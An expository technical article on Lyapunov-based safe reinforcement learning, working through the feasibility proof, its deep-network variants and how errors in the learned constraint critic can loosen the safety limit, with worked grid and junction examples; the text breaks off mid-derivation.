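# Estimation errors in the baseline constraint value of Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning

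## What does the Lyapunov construction guarantee when every value is exact?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions keep its long-run cost low. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a robot should reach its goal quickly without damaging itself or the people around it, ideally even while it is still learning. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for keeping the agent within a cost limit throughout training. The method starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already respects the limit, and uses that policy's expected safety cost to calculate how far the next policy may depart from it.

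The proof assumes that this expected safety cost is known exactly. Versions of the method for large problems learn it with a neural network, so their estimate has some error, and the next policy may exceed the safety limit as a result. It is easiest to find where errors can enter by first following the proof with exact values.

### The decision problem and its limit

A Markov decision process consists of states $x$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(x'|x,a)$ of landing in state $x'$ after taking action $a$ in state $x$, and a task cost $c(x,a)$ for each step. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a|x)$ to each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second cost as well, the constraint cost $d(x)$, which lies between 0 and some maximum $D_{\max}$ and measures harm: 1 for every step on an obstacle, say. It also has a start state $x_0$ and a limit $d_0$. The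 constraint value of a policy is the total constraint cost to expect when following it from state $x$:

$$D_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d(x_t)\ \Big|\ \pi,\,x\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which acts as an effective number of steps. The agent minimises expected total task cost subject to $D_\pi(x_0)\le d_0$, and a policy that meets this condition is called feasible. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses this discounted form. The 2018 paper has no discount and assumes that every episode ends within a bounded number of steps $\overline{T}$. The same arguments apply there, with episode length replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$.

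The limit applies to the expected cost. Ignoring the discount, a policy that hits no obstacles in nine episodes out of ten and fifty in the tenth has an expected cost of 5, so it is feasible when $d_0=5$. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the CMDP guarantee as statistical, since individual violations remain possible. In the papers on this method, "safe" means feasible in expectation from the start state, and Chow and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from the hard constraints of control theory.

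The usual way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as typical. This method adds the constraint cost to the task cost with a weight, and adjusts the weight until the limit holds. The intermediate policies can break the limit before the weight is right. The Lyapunov method is meant to make those policies feasible too.

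One more tool is necessary, the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and the constraint cost $d$ it turns any function $V$ of the state into another:

$$T_{\pi,d}[V](x)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\Big[d(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big]$$

If $V$ is a guess at future constraint cost, $T_{\pi,d}[V](x)$ is the cost of one real step under $\pi$ plus the discounted guess for wherever that step leads. The operator is monotone, so if $V\le W$ in every state, then $T_{\pi,d}[V]\le T_{\pi,d}[W]$ in every state. It is also a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest gap between any two functions to at most $\gamma$ times its size. Applying it repeatedly to any bounded starting guess therefore converges to $D_\pi$, the only function it leaves unchanged.

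### Why a Lyapunov function bounds the cost

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system runs, and engineers use it to prove that the system is stable. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses the term in this sense. Chow and his co-authors borrowed the idea of proving a global property from a local inequality, but their function bounds constraint cost and does not prove stability.

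Let $\pi_B$ be a feasible policy, the baseline. A function $L\ge 0$ of the state belongs to the Lyapunov set of $\pi_B$ if

$$T_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)\le L(x)\ \text{ for every state } x,\qquad\text{and}\qquad L(x_0)\le d_0 .$$

Such an $L$ admits every policy $\pi$ that satisfies the same inequality with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_B$: $T_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)$ in every state $x$. The papers call these policies $L$-induced. All of them are feasible, and the proof is short.

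Start from $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$. Apply the operator to both sides. By monotonicity $T_{\pi,d}^2[L]\le T_{\pi,d}[L]$, and the right-hand side is already at most $L$. Each further application gives the same result, so $T_{\pi,d}^k[L]\le L$ for every $k$. As $k$ grows the left-hand side converges to $D_\pi$, by the contraction property. Hence $D_\pi(x)\le L(x)$ in every state, and at the start state

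$$D_\pi(x_0)\le L(x_0)\le d_0 .$$

These lines do not use the baseline. They hold for any function $L$ with $L(x_0)\le d_0$ and any policy that satisfies the inequality. The condition on $\pi_B$ ensures that at least one policy, the baseline itself, satisfies it. Without that condition, a function could meet the limit at the start state even though no policy satisfies the inequality.

The simplest member of the set is the baseline's own constraint value. It satisfies $T_{\pi_B,d}[D_{\pi_B}]=D_{\pi_B}$, and $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\le d_0$ because the baseline is feasible. But this choice is restrictive. It admits a policy only if following that policy for one step, and the baseline afterward, does not raise the expected constraint cost from any state. The agent therefore cannot use the budget, $d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$, which is the part of the limit that the baseline leaves unused.

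### Spreading the budget over the states

To give the agent the budget, Chow and his co-authors add an auxiliary cost $\epsilon(x)\ge 0$ to the constraint cost and take the baseline's value for the sum:

$$L_\epsilon(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(d(x_t)+\epsilon(x_t)\big)\ \Big|\ \pi_B,\,x\Big]$$

This function obeys $L_\epsilon=T_{\pi_B,d}[L_\epsilon]+\epsilon$, so the first Lyapunov condition holds with slack exactly $\epsilon(x)$ in each state $x$. The remaining step is to choose $\epsilon$ so that $L_\epsilon(x_0)\le d_0$.

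The form comes from Lemma 1 of the 2018 paper, according to which some auxiliary cost makes $L_\epsilon$ equal to $D_{\pi^*}$, the constraint value of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. To find it, write down the equation that $D_{\pi^*}$ satisfies under $\pi^*$, require that it also satisfy the equation for $L_\epsilon$ under $\pi_B$, and subtract:

$$\epsilon(x)=\gamma\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,D_{\pi^*}(x')$$

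(The appendix has the difference the other way round. This is a slip without consequences, since the later steps use only a bound on the size of $\epsilon$.) This $\epsilon$ is negative wherever the optimal policy moves towards cheaper states than the baseline does, and there $L_\epsilon$ fails the baseline's own inequality. Strictly speaking it is then outside the Lyapunov set. The paper's next step mends this. It replaces $\epsilon$ by an upper bound on its size, in discounted form

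$$\epsilon^*(x)=\frac{2D_{\max}\,D_{TV}(\pi^*\|\pi_B)(x)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum over actions of the absolute differences in probability. Since $\epsilon^*$ is never negative, $L_{\epsilon^*}$ passes the baseline's inequality and lies above both $D_{\pi_B}$ and $D_{\pi^*}$.

Nobody can compute $\epsilon^*$ without knowing $\pi^*$, however, and $\pi^*$ is what the agent is looking for. So the algorithms use a substitute, the largest auxiliary cost that the budget can pay for. Let $\mu_B(x)$ be the expected discounted number of visits that the baseline makes to state $x$ from the start state. Then $L_\epsilon(x_0)=D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\sum_x\mu_B(x)\epsilon(x)$, and the linear program that is equation 5 of the 2018 paper becomes

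$$\max_{\epsilon\ge 0}\ \sum_x\epsilon(x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_x\mu_B(x)\,\epsilon(x)\le d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

Each state has a price, $\mu_B(x)$, and the program buys as much auxiliary cost as it can. The cheapest purchase is to put everything on the state $\underline{x}$ that the baseline visits least, with $\epsilon(\underline{x})=(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0))/\mu_B(\underline{x})$ and zero elsewhere. If one insists on the same $\epsilon$ in every state, the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the answer is

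$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big).$$

In the undiscounted version, the divisor is the expected episode length under the baseline. When finding this length takes too much computation, Chow and colleagues suggest using the upper bound $\overline{T}$ instead, which can only make $\epsilon$ smaller and so preserves feasibility.

The later algorithms use a constant $\epsilon$, which is the better choice. Chow and his co-authors motivate the linear program by remarking that a larger auxiliary cost admits a larger set of policies. This is true when $\epsilon$ is constant, but it can fail when $\epsilon$ varies from state to state, because auxiliary cost placed on one state also raises $L$ in the states that lead there, and actions heading that way are then assigned a higher cost. Putting the whole budget on a rarely visited state maximises the program's objective but may allow the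 agent almost no new behaviour.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, object that the Lyapunov method has to solve a linear program at every step, and that replacing it with heuristics loses theoretical guarantees. With exact values, the constant $\epsilon$ still guarantees feasibility, because the proof holds for any non-negative $\epsilon$ that fits the budget, whether or not it maximises anything.

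### The constraint in each state

The condition $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$ is not yet in a form that an algorithm can use conveniently. Writing out both sides for $L=L_\epsilon$ gives

$$d(x)+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a|x)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)L(x')\ \le\ d(x)+\epsilon(x)+\gamma\sum_a\pi_B(a|x)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)L(x').$$

The term $d(x)$ cancels. Moving the baseline's sum to the left leaves a sum over actions weighted by $\pi-\pi_B$. Those weights add up to zero, so anything that is the same for all actions can go inside the sum for free. Putting $d(x)+\epsilon(x)$ there completes the action-value form $Q_L(x,a)=d(x)+\epsilon(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)L(x')$, and the result is the per-state constraint:

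$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a)\ \le\ \epsilon(x)\qquad\text{for every state }x .$$

The limit on whole trajectories is now one linear inequality per state, and it simplifies further when $\epsilon$ is constant. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) shows that $Q_L(x,a)$ then equals $Q_D(x,a)+\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $Q_D(x,a)$ is the baseline's expected constraint cost after first taking action $a$ in state $x$. The extra term is the same for every action and drops out, so $Q_D$ can replace $Q_L$. The baseline's total cost from the start state then determines the right-hand side of the constraint, through the budget, and the differences in $Q_D$ between actions determine the left-hand side.

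Sikchi and colleagues interpret the inequality as a tolerance that lets the new policy incur up to $\epsilon$ more cost than the baseline at every step. The discounted sum of this extra cost is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is the budget. The bound $D_\pi\le L$ applies in every state, so the new policy's expected remaining cost from any state exceeds the baseline's by at most the budget. It may still exceed $d_0$ in states where the baseline's does.

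As a small example, a robot starts at a junction, where the constraint cost is zero. From there it can either take a detour that brings it back to the junction or cut through a hazard, which has a constraint cost of 1 and always leads back to the junction. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $d_0=2$, and let the baseline always take the detour. Then $D_{\pi_B}$ is 0 at the junction and 1 at the hazard, the budget is 2, and the constant auxiliary cost is $0.1\times 2=0.2$. Cutting through has $Q_D=0.9$ and the detour has $Q_D=0$, so a policy that cuts through with probability $p$ must satisfy $0.9p\le 0.2$, which means $p$ can be at most about 0.222.

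The true constraint value of that policy is 1.67, below the limit of 2. The robot could not use the remaining 0.33 of tolerance because the hazard state has its own allowance of 0.2 per visit, and the robot has no choice of action there. The unrestricted linear program has no solution in this example. The baseline never visits the hazard, so auxiliary cost placed there uses up none of the tolerance, and the maximum is infinite. If the junction gets no auxiliary cost, the constraint there forces $p=0$ and the robot learns nothing, however much is placed at the hazard.

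### Repeating the step

Safe policy iteration turns this into a training procedure. It starts with a feasible policy $\pi_0$. In round $k$, it takes the current policy $\pi_k$ as the baseline and computes $D_{\pi_k}$ along with the auxiliary cost $\epsilon_k$ and the Lyapunov function $L_k$. It then evaluates the task cost of $\pi_k$ and forms $\pi_{k+1}$ by choosing, in every state, the action probabilities with the lowest expected task cost among those that meet the per-state constraint.

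Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper guarantees that if $\pi_k$ is feasible, so is $\pi_{k+1}$. Because $\pi_k$ is feasible, its budget is not negative, so $\epsilon=0$ satisfies the linear program's constraints and a Lyapunov function exists with $L_k(x_0)\le d_0$. The current policy satisfies the constraint built from it, so the update has at least one candidate. The chosen policy $\pi_{k+1}$ satisfies $T_{\pi_{k+1},d}[L_k]\le L_k$ in every state, and applying the operator repeatedly gives $D_{\pi_{k+1}}(x_0)\le L_k(x_0)\le d_0$. So $\pi_{k+1}$ is feasible and can serve as the next baseline.

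The proposition also guarantees that task cost never rises in any state from one round to the next, since keeping $\pi_k$ is always an option. It further guarantees that the sequence of policies converges if one adds a strictly concave term to the linear program and a strictly convex term to the policy update, which makes the solution of each unique.

In the junction example, suppose task cost falls the more often the robot cuts through the hazard. The first round gives $p=0.222$ and a constraint value of 1.67. That leaves a budget of only 0.33, and the second round raises $p$ to 0.267, with a constraint value of 1.94. The third gives 0.276 and 1.99. The iteration approaches the largest feasible probability, 0.278, from below. Each round computes its allowance from what the previous round left unused, which is harmless here because that leftover is exact.

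Chow and colleagues ran safe policy iteration with known transition probabilities on a 25-by-25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a destination with few moves and few obstacle crossings. They varied the share of obstacles from 0 to one half, and at every density the algorithm returned a feasible policy with good task performance. The proof already guarantees feasibility here, so the performance result is more informative. It shows that the agent was not stuck near its cautious baseline, whereas older methods with more conservative constraints were.

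The induction places no limit on step size, unlike the otherwise similar theorem of Satija and colleagues. Their theorem also replaces the trajectory limit with constraints on single states, for episodes of at most $T$ steps, but its proof of feasibility requires successive policies to stay within a total variation distance of $(d_0-D_{\pi_k}(x_0))/(2D_{\max}T^2)$ in every state. A change that small cannot use more than half the budget, regardless of the constraint. At the junction, with $T$ replaced by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, this limit would let $p$ move by 0.01 in the first round, while the Lyapunov constraint lets it move by 0.22.

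### Feasible is not the same as optimal

The 2018 paper proves a second kind of result, and it is easy to run the two together. Theorem 1 is about optimality: the function $L_{\epsilon^*}$ admits an optimal policy, provided that the baseline is already close to one. Theorem 2 adds that dynamic programming restricted to the admitted policies then finds the optimum. The proviso is Assumption 1, in discounted form

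$$\max_x\epsilon^*(x)\ \le\ D_{\max}\cdot\min\left\{\frac{(1-\gamma)\big(d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big)}{D_{\max}},\ \frac{D_{\max}-(1-\gamma)\overline{D}}{D_{\max}+(1-\gamma)\overline{D}}\right\},$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the largest constraint value that any policy has in any state. The first term in the braces keeps $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0)$ within the limit. The second makes sure that $\pi^*$ passes the inequality. An anonymous referee for the NeurIPS conference, reviewing *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, singled out a safe baseline and this closeness to the optimum as the two key assumptions of the work. They support different conclusions, though. Feasibility needs the first and makes no use of the second.

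Assumption 1 is very demanding. Chow and his co-authors concede that it is hard to check without a good estimate of the distance between $\pi_B$ and $\pi^*$. More seriously, if the optimal policy uses the whole limit, the assumption can hold only when the baseline is already optimal. Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. A deviation at one step can add at most $\gamma D_{\max}\tau/(1-\gamma)$ to the expected constraint cost, and there are $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps, so the constraint values of the two policies at the start state differ by at most $\gamma D_{\max}\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. When the optimal policy uses the whole limit, this difference is the budget. But the first term of Assumption 1 requires a budget of at least $2D_{\max}\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. Both can hold only if $\tau=0$, which means the two policies are the same.

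So when the limit binds, Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for a baseline that still needs improving. If the optimal policy stays below the limit, the theorem can apply, but then the limit was not what kept the task cost high. In the junction example, $\epsilon^*$ is 5.6 at the junction, while Assumption 1 requires at most 0.2, yet the iteration still approaches the optimum. Chow and colleagues state that their iterative algorithms have no optimality guarantee and that the near-optimal results are an empirical finding. These limitations do not affect Proposition 1.

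### What the proof of feasibility takes as given

The guarantee requires a feasible baseline policy, meaning one whose true constraint value satisfies $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\le d_0$. Otherwise the budget is negative, no $\epsilon\ge 0$ satisfies the linear program, and the induction cannot start.

$D_{\pi_B}$ has to be exact at the start state because it sets the budget, and at every other state because $L$ is built from it. If a program computes $\epsilon$ from an estimate of $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ that is too low, the true $L$ can still satisfy $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$ with that $\epsilon$. The policy's constraint value at $x_0$ is then still at most $L(x_0)$, but $L(x_0)$ is above $d_0$.

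The transition probabilities must also be exact. They appear in $Q_L$, in the visit counts of the linear program, and in the operator that the proof applies repeatedly. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the 2018 theory covers finite, known CMDPs, and that the support for large or unknown ones was empirical.

Finally, the new policy has to meet its constraint in every state, including states the baseline rarely enters, because the monotonicity argument needs the inequality to hold everywhere. If it fails in a single state, the second application of the operator can carry the excess to every state from which the new policy reaches that one, possibly including the start state. On a finite problem with a known model, a computer can check every state. The deep versions have only a sample of states and use a learned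 critic in place of $D_{\pi_B}$.

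## Where do the algorithms replace exact values with learned ones?

Safe policy iteration uses the baseline's constraint value at the start state to set the budget, and the cost of each action in every state to check the new policy. With a known model, a computer can find both by solving linear equations. This is impossible for a robot that perceives the world through a laser scanner, because it has too many states and nobody knows its exact transition probabilities. The deep versions of the method therefore learn both.

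Safe DQN and safe DPI, the first of these algorithms, come from the 2018 paper and suit problems with a small set of possible actions. The 2019 and 2020 papers extend the method to continuous actions, such as speeds and turning rates.

### Safe DQN and safe DPI

A Q-network takes a state and returns an estimated future cost for each action. Both 2018 algorithms train three of them: $\hat Q$ for the task cost, $\hat Q_D$ for the constraint cost (the constraint critic), and $\hat Q_T$ for the number of steps left in the episode. They need the third because the 2018 setting has no discount. If the auxiliary cost is a constant $\hat\epsilon$, the baseline incurs it once per step until the episode ends, so the Lyapunov function is the constraint value plus $\hat\epsilon$ times the expected number of remaining steps. Chow and colleagues accordingly build its action-value form from two networks:

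$$\hat Q_L(x,a)=\hat Q_D(x,a)+\hat\epsilon\,\hat Q_T(x,a),\qquad \hat\epsilon=\frac{d_0-\hat D(x_0)}{\hat T(x_0)}.$$

Here $\hat D(x_0)=\sum_a\pi_k(a|x_0)\hat Q_D(x_0,a)$ is the estimated constraint value of the current baseline $\pi_k$ at the start state, and $\hat T(x_0)$ is the corresponding average of $\hat Q_T$. If the networks were exact, both formulas would be exact for a constant auxiliary cost. The $\hat Q_T$ term stays in the constraint, unlike its discounted counterpart, because an action that prolongs the episode incurs $\hat\epsilon$ more often and so has a higher $\hat Q_L$.

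The agent stores every step it takes in a replay buffer, as a record of the state $x$, the action $a$, the two costs and the next state $x'$. Training draws small batches from this buffer and moves the networks' outputs toward the targets

$$y_D=d(x)+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,\hat Q_D(x',a'),\qquad y_T=1+\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,\hat Q_T(x',a').$$

Each target adds one observed step to the network's own estimate for the next state. This is temporal-difference learning. It tries to shrink the Bellman residual, the amount by which an estimated value function fails its one-step consistency equation. (The printed gradient step for safe DQN has the wrong sign and would push the outputs away from their targets. The loss printed for safe DPI is also off: it adds the next state's estimate correctly, but the update has no delayed copy of the network in it.)

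The grid-world experiments used a delayed copy of the network to keep the targets from shifting at every training step. In each iteration, Chow and colleagues collected one episode of 100 steps and ran ten training steps on batches of 128 records. They refreshed the delayed copy every ten iterations and the baseline every fifty, so the targets changed about five times per baseline. Each refresh amounts to at most one application of the Bellman operator. Even a network that fitted every target perfectly would therefore estimate the cost of following the new baseline for about five steps and earlier baselines after that.

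The targets average over the actions $\pi_k$ could take in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. So a step recorded under an older policy is still a valid sample for evaluating the current one, although the older policies determine which states and actions the buffer contains.

Safe DQN and safe DPI differ mainly in the target for the task-cost network. Safe DQN computes it using the best policy that the constraint allows in the next state, as in value iteration, while safe DPI uses $\pi_k$, as in policy iteration. The constraint networks evaluate $\pi_k$ in both algorithms.

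To improve the policy, the algorithms solve a linear program for each state in a batch, which gives the action probabilities that minimise the expected $\hat Q$ subject to $\sum_a(\pi-\pi_k)(a|x)\,\hat Q_L(x,a)\le\hat\epsilon$. These solutions cover only the batch states, so the algorithms then train a policy network to imitate them, which is called distillation. Distillation does not enforce the constraint, so the network can violate it in batch states if it fits the solutions imperfectly, or in other states if it generalises badly.

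Chow and colleagues also suggest a partial update, $\pi_{k+1}=(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha\pi'$, where $\pi'$ solves the linear program and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The left-hand side of the constraint is linear in the policy and zero for $\pi_k$, so the mixture uses at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the allowance $\hat\epsilon$. This leaves some room for error but slows learning.

### Projecting the policy's parameters

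With continuous actions, the sum in the per-state constraint becomes an integral, and solving a linear program in each state is no longer practical. The later papers instead build on two policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network in the direction that lowers its expected cost. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a single action for each state, and can learn from replayed data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses fresh data from the current policy and penalises large changes to it. These papers use a discount factor $\gamma$, so they don't need the stopping-time network, and the auxiliary cost is $\hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d_0-\hat D(x_0))$.

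The first way to impose the constraint is θ-projection, and its DDPG and PPO versions are SDDPG and SPPO. Let $\theta_B$ be the baseline's parameters. Chow and colleagues replace the left-hand side of the per-state constraint with its first-order expansion around $\theta_B$:

$$(\theta-\theta_B)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat Q_D(x,a)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_B}\ \le\ \hat\epsilon\qquad\text{for every state }x.$$

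The expansion omits terms that grow with the square of the step. The algorithm keeps the step short by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones.

That still leaves one inequality for each of infinitely many states. Requiring the worst state to satisfy it would be equivalent, but the maximum over states is not differentiable and can make training unstable. So the algorithm imposes a single inequality, $(\theta-\theta_B)^\top b\le\hat\epsilon$, where $b$ is the gradient averaged over sampled states.

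The best step now has a closed form, which Chow and colleagues adapt from an earlier method. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task cost, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Then

$$\theta=\theta_B-\frac{1}{\beta}H^{-1}(g+\lambda b),\qquad \lambda=\left[\frac{-\beta\hat\epsilon-g^\top H^{-1}b}{b^\top H^{-1}b}\right]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. If the step that is best for the task stays within the allowance, $\lambda$ is zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring the predicted increase in constraint cost down to $\hat\epsilon$.

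SPPO takes a step in this direction. In the pseudo-code, SDDPG computes $\lambda$ by the same formula but then takes a plain gradient step without $H^{-1}$, so its update need not satisfy even the linearised constraint. (The pseudo-code also has the task critic where the constraint critic belongs in the formula for $b$, which must be a misprint, since $b$ would then equal $g$.)

### Averaging leads to the CPO constraint

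The earlier method is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed for the same kind of problem. Its constraint turns out to be the averaged one. Dividing the averaged inequality by $1-\gamma$ and inserting the formula for the auxiliary cost gives, with exact values,

$$D_{\pi_B}(x_0)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\theta-\theta_B)^\top\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_D(x_i,a)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_B}\le d_0 .$$

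CPO's linearised constraint has the same form, with the advantage $A_D(x,a)=Q_D(x,a)-D_{\pi_B}(x)$ in place of $Q_D$. Subtracting $D_{\pi_B}(x)$ does not change the gradient, because that term does not depend on the action. The two constraints therefore agree if the states $x_i$ follow the baseline's discounted visit frequencies.

Unlike SPPO, CPO has a line search, which shortens each computed step until sample estimates satisfy the constraint without the linearisation. This check can catch errors caused by the linearisation, but it is wrong if the estimated advantages are wrong. Chow and colleagues include CPO without the line search in their own class of algorithms, and use SPPO to represent CPO in their experiments. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the constraint, restating CPO's local problem and building on it.

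Averaging removes the property that made the original proof work for steps of any size. An identity that Achiam and colleagues use shows why:

$$D_\pi(x_0)-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_D(x,a)\big].$$

This average is over the states that the *new* policy visits. The per-state constraint limits the expected advantage to $\epsilon$ in every state, so the extra cost stays within the budget whichever states the new policy visits. Constraining only the average over the baseline's states does not guarantee this, because the new policy may spend more time in states where the expected advantage exceeds $\epsilon$. The averaged constraint is therefore reliable only while the two policies visit similar states. Achiam and colleagues bound the possible excess by a term that grows with the permitted KL divergence.

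### Projecting the action

The second way to impose the constraint, a-projection, keeps a separate inequality for each state. The policy network proposes an action $\pi_\theta(x)$, and a final "safety layer" corrects it if necessary. Dalal and colleagues introduced such a layer in 2018 for limits on single steps. For a policy that outputs one action, the per-state constraint lets $Q_D(x,a)$ exceed $Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))$ by at most $\epsilon$. The layer approximates this difference linearly, using the critic's slope at the baseline action, $s(x)=\nabla_a\hat Q_D(x,a)|_{a=\pi_B(x)}$.

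According to Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper by Chow and colleagues, the corrected action is

$$a^*(x)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_\theta(x)+\eta\,\pi_B(x)-\lambda^*(x)\,s(x),$$

$$\lambda^*(x)=\left[\frac{(1-\eta)\,s(x)^\top\big(\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_B(x)\big)-\hat\epsilon}{s(x)^\top s(x)}\right]_+ .$$

The weight $\eta \in [0, 1)$ pulls the action toward the baseline. The rest of the formula subtracts just enough of the slope to satisfy the linear constraint. In the 2019 report, Chow and colleagues give the formula without $\eta$ and with a plus sign before $\lambda^*$. The plus sign is an error because it would push the action further past the limit and double the excess.

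For example, suppose the baseline drives at 1 metre per second and the network proposes 2. The critic's slope is 0.5 per metre per second, $\hat\epsilon$ is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0. The proposal's predicted extra cost is 0.5, which is 0.3 above $\hat\epsilon$. So $\lambda^*=0.3/0.25=1.2$, and the layer returns a speed of 1.4 metres per second, with a predicted extra cost of 0.2. The 2019 formula would return 2.6 metres per second.

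The DDPG and PPO versions are SDDPG-a and SPPO-a (called SDDPG-modular and SPPO-modular in 2019). Because the layer works in the agent's current state, these algorithms don't need distillation or averaging over states. The pseudo-code for θ-projection also ends with this layer, although the text presents the two projections as alternatives.

The linear approximation can still let unsafe actions through the layer. If the baseline stays far from a wall, small changes in steering barely affect its constraint cost, so the slope at the baseline action is close to zero. The linear constraint then permits a large swerve, even one that hits the wall. The slope may also be wrong, because training fits the critic's values, and a network can match those closely but still have inaccurate slopes.

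### One critic, two uses

Distillation, linearisation and averaging would cause errors even if the critic were perfect. The critic's own errors enter every version of the method twice:

| Algorithms | Use at the start state | Use in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Safe DQN, safe DPI | $\hat\epsilon=(d_0-\hat D(x_0))/\hat T(x_0)$ | compare actions by $\hat Q_D+\hat\epsilon\,\hat Q_T$ |
| SDDPG, SPPO | $\hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d_0-\hat D(x_0))$ | predict the average change in $\hat Q_D$ when $\theta$ changes |
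| SDDPG-a, SPPO-a | $\hat\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(d_0-\hat D(x_0))$ | take the slope of $\hat Q_D$ at the baseline action |

The DDPG versions train the critic by reducing the squared Bellman residual, and may use replayed data. The PPO versions use generalised advantage estimation, which combines observed costs over several steps with a network's predictions. An advantage is a difference between costs, so it cannot supply the budget, and the pseudo-code for the PPO versions uses the constraint critic's value at $x_0$ for this, as it does for the DDPG versions.

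The level error, $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)-\hat D(x_0)$, changes the right-hand side of the constraint. The action-difference error, which is the error in the critic's estimate of how much more constraint cost one action incurs than another in the same state, changes the left-hand side. The two errors are correlated because both come from one network. Suppose the network underestimates the cost of a hazard. The training targets pass this underestimate back to the actions that lead there, so the estimated costs of those actions are also too low. If the baseline sometimes enters the hazard, $\hat D(x_0)$ is too low as well, which makes the computed budget too large, and both errors loosen the constraint.

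In the junction example, the baseline after the first round cuts through the hazard with probability 0.222 and has a constraint value of 1.67. Cutting through costs 0.75 more than the detour, and the exact auxiliary cost is 0.033, so the probability may rise by 0.044. If the critic underestimates every cost by a fifth, its value at the start state is 1.33, which doubles the apparent budget and raises $\hat\epsilon$ to 0.067. The estimated difference between the actions also shrinks to 0.6, which loosens the constraint by another factor of 1.25. Together, the two errors let the probability rise by 0.111, two and a half times the correct amount, and the resulting policy violates the limit.

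Adding the same constant to every output of $\hat Q_D$ shifts the estimated constraint value of the baseline but doesn't change the differences between actions. If $\hat Q_D$ is wrong only for an action the baseline never takes, the baseline estimate can still be correct while comparisons with that action are wrong.

CPO partly separates the two estimates. Achiam and colleagues estimate the baseline's total constraint cost from sampled trajectories and use a neural value function for the advantages. The continuous-action algorithms of Chow and colleagues could do the same, because each round already begins by sampling trajectories from $x_0$ under the baseline. Averaging the discounted constraint costs along these trajectories would estimate $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ without the critic, though the estimate would have sampling noise and omit costs incurred after the trajectories end. The action comparisons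 would still depend on learned values.

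## How far can an estimation error raise the true constraint cost?

According to Chow and colleagues, safe DPI keeps its policies safe during training as long as the value and policy networks have low errors. In the 2020 paper, they concede that the continuous-action algorithms ignore approximation error and so have no provable safety guarantee. CPO has the same gap, since Achiam and colleagues bound its worst violation only for exact advantages. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* extends their bound to limits on the probability of a high total cost, and notes that both bounds leave out errors in the estimated advantages and expected costs.

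We can calculate how low the errors have to be, although the papers on the Lyapunov method do not include this calculation. The derivation here starts from an identity published in 2002 and assumes nothing about how the critic learned its values.

### From an exact identity to a bound

Let $\pi_+$ be the new policy. The identity is the one that showed why averaging weakens CPO's constraint. It goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. In terms of constraint cost it reads

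$$D_{\pi_+}(x_0)-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_+}\Big[\sum_a(\pi_+-\pi_B)(a|x)\,Q_D(x,a)\Big].$$

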